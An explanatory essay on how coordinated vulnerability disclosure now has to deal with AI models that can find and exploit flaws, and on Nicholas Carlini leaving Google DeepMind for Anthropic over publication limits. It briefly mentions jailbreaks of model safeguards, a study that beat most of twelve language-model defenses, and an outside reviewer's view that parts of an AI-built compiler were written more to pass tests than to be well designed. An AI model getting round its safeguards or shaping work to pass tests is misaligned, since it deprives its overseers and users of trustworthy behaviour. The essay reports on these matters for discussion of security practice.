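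Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week and receives ten valid reports a week, each with a 90-day deadline. If the volunteer fixes them in order, the thirty-third report arrives in the fourth week and waits 92 days for its fix. Every later report misses its deadline by more. After three months, this one project has about a hundred unfixed flaws, more than Project Zero had published without a patch in its history.

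Project Zero's defense of fixed deadlines relied on unpatched flaws being rare and exploits being expensive to build. Both assumptions are now weaker. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, could find and exploit flaws on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). But giving maintainers more time is also risky, because other people's models can find the same flaws in the meantime. Overloaded maintainers most need help with the repairs, such as a tested patch attached to each report.

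In April 2026 Anthropic applied a version of coordinated disclosure to a model, Mythos Preview, by giving it only to selected organizations for use in securing their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Defenders had only a short head start, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

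OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined more than 100 others in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

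### Publishing in July, withholding in December

Two announcements about cryptography show how much disclosure depends on whether a flawed system is in use. In July 2026 Anthropic published details of two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in production. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, and public attacks on the candidates can show which ones deserve trust.

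On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat, that the official US post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that everyone should switch to those standards sooner. The statement doesn't mention Carlini.

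This flaw has a known fix, but 90 days is far too little time to apply it. Even the two companies, which had planned to spread their own switch over several years, now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods before then would help attackers much more than defenders, who have to make the same switch whichever algorithm is weak. The public warning gives defenders the information they need most.

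The main drawback is that outside cryptographers can't check the claim or judge its urgency. Britain's cybersecurity agency has provided some independent confirmation. After a briefing from the US, it said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI argued in defense of their research that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Carlini has long argued much the same. But the second argument also implies that secrecy has limited value, because an adversary who makes the same discovery won't need the companies' methods. Project Zero learned from its years without deadlines that people put off repairs when nothing forces them to hurry. The companies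 have set a date for their own switch but not for publishing their findings.

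## Why did Carlini leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and what has followed?

On March 5, 2025, Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years, largely because approval to publish had become so hard to get. A researcher at a company needs the employer's approval even after everyone affected by a flaw has had 90 days to fix it. His announcement was a much shorter version of a document he had sent to colleagues, with a new part about what he would do next.

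### The complaint

Carlini argued that the science of security and of flaws in machine learning "should be open by default", because the field has a lot to learn in little time and researchers need to learn from each other. He also argued that scientists should write papers for scientists, without promotional gloss or legal hedging. A company could honor the first belief and still violate the second, for example by approving every paper but having its lawyers soften the findings.

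Carlini wrote that DeepMind's leadership shared neither belief, so getting a paper approved had become considerably harder than when he joined Google. Outsiders might not have noticed because his papers kept appearing, but he had managed that only through his "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

He blamed the leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers, who he said had supported him in every way possible. He also admitted it was a privilege to be able to quit an otherwise fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying", and he thought people who have that privilege have a responsibility to use it.

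He had given his Google colleagues the details and suggestions for a better process, but he saw no compelling public interest in publishing them. Readers can't check the complaint because the post's only evidence is his word. They don't know which papers ran into trouble, what the reviewers objected to, or whether the reviewers wanted to stop a paper, delay it or reword it. Withholding the details is consistent with his calls for openness, which are about flaws in machine learning, not disputes at work.

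### What other DeepMind researchers said

Some support came about four weeks later, when the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Fortune, 2026). Work that could expose weaknesses in products had become especially hard to publish. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

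Carlini writes papers of this kind, so the report makes his general complaint more believable, but it doesn't confirm his particular case. While at Google, he published two attacks on OpenAI's models, in November 2023 and March 2024, so any ban on such work either came later or had gaps that a persistent researcher could get through.

Nolan wrote that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. DeepMind was replying to the newspaper, not to Carlini, and as Nolan summarized the reply, it neither disputed nor explained the embargo.

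Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, wanted much more openness than Carlini did. She told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness, and doubted that DeepMind would now release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. Carlini objected to secrecy about how models fail, but was content for a company to keep its best methods for building them to itself.

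Publication rules also don't explain most departures from DeepMind. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year before August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. Zeki's founder noted that the losses coincided with the tighter rules. But the five current and former employees who explained the recent departures to Nolan cited rivals' pay, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic stock before those companies went public.

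### Why a company might hold a paper back

The easiest reason to defend for delaying publication is to give someone time to fix the flaw. Carlini accepts such delays and had kept the ChatGPT attack private for 90 days himself. But a six-month embargo is about twice as long, and its reported purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting. The length of that kind of delay depends on how long a result stays useful to a rival, not on how long a repair takes.

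Legal exposure is also a real concern. But getting OpenAI's permission for the model-stealing attack didn't stop that paper from being published, and the wait doesn't seem to have harmed science.

The main conflict between a company's interests and Carlini's beliefs is over withholding research for commercial reasons. A Google paper about a flaw in ChatGPT can look like an attack on a competitor even when it is entirely accurate, and OpenAI could respond with papers about Gemini, Google's model. A cautious manager might prefer to avoid this exchange, but it would benefit customers of both companies. If every company avoids such exchanges, flaws in commercial models will be revealed mainly by outsiders, who have less access and less legal support.

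Another objection would apply even to a researcher with no employer. Random Developer (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Random Developer's Shortform* that the usual disclosure rules depend on flaws being fixable. If nobody can fix a flaw, publishing it may mostly help attackers. But the ChatGPT case showed that a warning can be useful without a patch. The lack of a fix therefore isn't enough to justify silence, though it does mean someone has to consider who could act on the news.

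"Open by default" allows exceptions, and Carlini has made some. For example, he left the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo out of a paper at OpenAI's request. He didn't say in the post who should decide on an exception or how strong the reasons must be.

### Choosing Anthropic

Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic and a new security nonprofit. He had several potential funders for the nonprofit and had worked out much of the logistics. He also briefly considered applying for a university post.

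Carlini chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and a company that trains them might let him influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at building things than at advising others on how to build them, which is much of what a professor or the head of a nonprofit does. He reasoned the same way in "Why I Attack", where he looked for work that matters and that he is good at. The choice was also easy to reverse. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and only he would be worse off, whereas he would need to give a nonprofit two or three years to avoid wasting its donors' money.

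The nonprofit would have addressed his complaint better, since it would have had no product to protect. By joining Anthropic instead, he gave up some independence for access.

### Another company with something to sell

Carlini himself raised the objection that he was leaving one large AI company because it got in his way, only to join another. He replied that what matters is what the people in a company want and what its procedures make easy or hard, since the company itself doesn't want anything. He had spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and said they all shared his interest in making the whole field safer.

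He also described which work he understood Anthropic to publish. The company doesn't count training the best models or designing products as research, so it keeps that work private. It does count safety as research and publishes it, on the grounds that everyone needs to be safe, nobody yet knows how, and safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Some staff work on security without publishing, because somebody has to build known good practice into the product.

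Carlini talked with people at Anthropic for twenty hours, but they were hoping to hire him. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He asked himself whether he trusted the company completely and answered "Absolutely not," and he committed to only one year.

The weakness in his reply is that people and procedures change, so assurances from particular people at Anthropic can be relied on only while those people have influence there. Google Brain had been his dream job until it merged with DeepMind and he began answering to different leaders. DeepMind changed again in August 2026, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control, as Nolan reported.

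Carlini's rule against public relations in papers is also hard to apply to his own subject. Measuring how well a model can hack is safety research, because it shows what attackers will soon be able to do, but it also advertises the model. On February 5, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it published his account of how a team of Claude agents had built a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Willison, in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, called this the most convincing story yet about the new model's abilities. He also noted that Carlini appeared in a short Anthropic video about its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Neither was a scientific paper, so neither breaks the rule, but Carlini, who left Google over that rule, now sometimes helps present his employer's products.

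### From adversarial examples to the harms of language models

Carlini kept publishing on attacks after the move. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that beat most of twelve defenses for language models, came out in October 2025. In *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay from that November based on a keynote to language model researchers, Carlini (2025) wrote that two or three years earlier he had worked almost entirely on problems like adversarial examples, data poisoning and model stealing. He now spent about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction, including models that automate hacking, and people tricking a model into helping them make a biological weapon, if models ever become capable of that.

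For years Carlini had opened his talks with a picture of a cat that a classifier mistakes for guacamole, and he now asked whether anyone actually cares about that. He didn't regret the eight years, because the field had learned a lot, but he said this particular threat had never been much to worry about. The concession is notable because he made his name with this work, but it doesn't affect the lesson about how researchers fool themselves when they test defenses.

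Most of the essay is a list of harms, and Carlini took both present and future ones seriously. He discussed rising electricity prices near data centers, a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide, malware that reads a victim's files and writes a personal blackmail letter, mass surveillance, and the possibility that a misaligned model kills everyone. He thought that last outcome unlikely but wanted people to answer the argument instead of laughing at it. He rejected the idea that work on one kind of harm takes researchers away from another. He wanted to recruit the people making models more capable, who by his rough count had written about 80% of that year's conference papers.

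In the essay, Carlini also describes where his openness might stop. He wrote that he would never restrict access to hammers or debuggers, but that he doesn't think just anyone should be free to enrich uranium in a garage. Language models still felt like tools to him, though he wouldn't promise that they always would. He suggested writing down conditions in advance. For example, he might support releasing models for anyone to download as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. This condition concerns releasing models rather than publishing flaws, but it is the sort of rule for exceptions that his March post lacked.

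Carlini told readers that he would profit from the success of language models and that they should keep this in mind when reading him. He believed he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits. His final answer on whether the models are worth it was "I don't know." Most of the specific failures he named were in other companies' products, ChatGPT and Grok. He cited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sign of how fast the danger was growing. Given thirty tries, it found 66% of the known flaws in a set of about a thousand programs, while the best model earlier that year had found around 13%.

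### What outsiders can check

In the same essay he predicted that models would soon find and exploit flaws nobody knew about. In March 2026 he described on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever how Claude did this. He said Anthropic had sent Mozilla 122 inputs that crashed its Firefox browser, and that Mozilla confirmed all of them as bugs and listed about 22 in the public catalog of security flaws. He checked other reports by hand before sending them because he didn't want to overwhelm maintainers with AI-written junk.

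Carlini still made the same argument for publicity. He said the world was nicer before anyone knew about Spectre, but the flaw was already there. He thought the best he could do was measure what models can do and "talk very loudly" about it. He wanted to track how well models write exploits but wasn't sure he wanted to make them better at it.

Claims like these are easier to verify than his complaint about DeepMind. Mozilla can dispute what he says about Firefox. The compiler's code was public, so Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, could review it. According to Willison, Lattner compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team and thought parts of it were written more to pass tests than to be well designed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a public dashboard where the company's security researchers list the flaws they have disclosed.

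Outsiders can check much less about models that Anthropic holds back. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates for its security claims and no comparison with existing automated tools. She said in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that experts could not validate the claims without even a limited release for independent testing. Her objection is uncomfortable for Carlini because it resembles his own case for openness. Some later results were more open. Anthropic published its attacks on cryptography in July, and Matthew Green (2026) discussed them at length the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*.

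None of this shows whether Anthropic kept its promise to let him publish. Carlini warned that from outside he had seemed to be "publishing just fine" at DeepMind while he fought for every paper, so a steady flow of work from Anthropic is poor evidence that approval is easy there. Better evidence would be a paper that embarrassed Anthropic without making its models look impressive, or an account from researchers there who had never received special assurances.

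It is just as hard to tell whether he has influenced models before release, as he hoped to. He told Security Cryptography Whatever that he gets new models slightly before the public, and that Anthropic pays him to find bugs partly because it wants to know what its models can do. This confirms that he has early access but doesn't show whether anything he found has changed a model or delayed its release.

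### After the first year

The year he had promised Anthropic ended in March 2026, and he stayed. He does not seem to have published his reasons or said whether the company had met his expectations. In the 2025 post, he wrote that he did not expect artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at nearly everything, within two or three years, but that if a year later it looked possible, he should probably reconsider his decision completely.

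By the time the year was up, his expectations had moved in that direction. On the March 2026 podcast he said that making models bigger keeps working, which he "didn't want to believe", and that he saw no end to the improvement over the next six to twelve months. That is well short of predicting general intelligence, and faster progress could equally be a reason to stay at a company that builds the models. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). His concern was not about what the companies let researchers publish.

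Carlini and two Anthropic colleagues were due to meet the Commerce Department in Washington on June 15, 2026, according to an Axios report that Willison quoted. The US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had taken models offline. Axios suggested that Anthropic could resolve the situation by making its models impossible to jailbreak, but said this might not be achievable, and Carlini's own attacks on such defenses are among the best reasons to doubt that it is.
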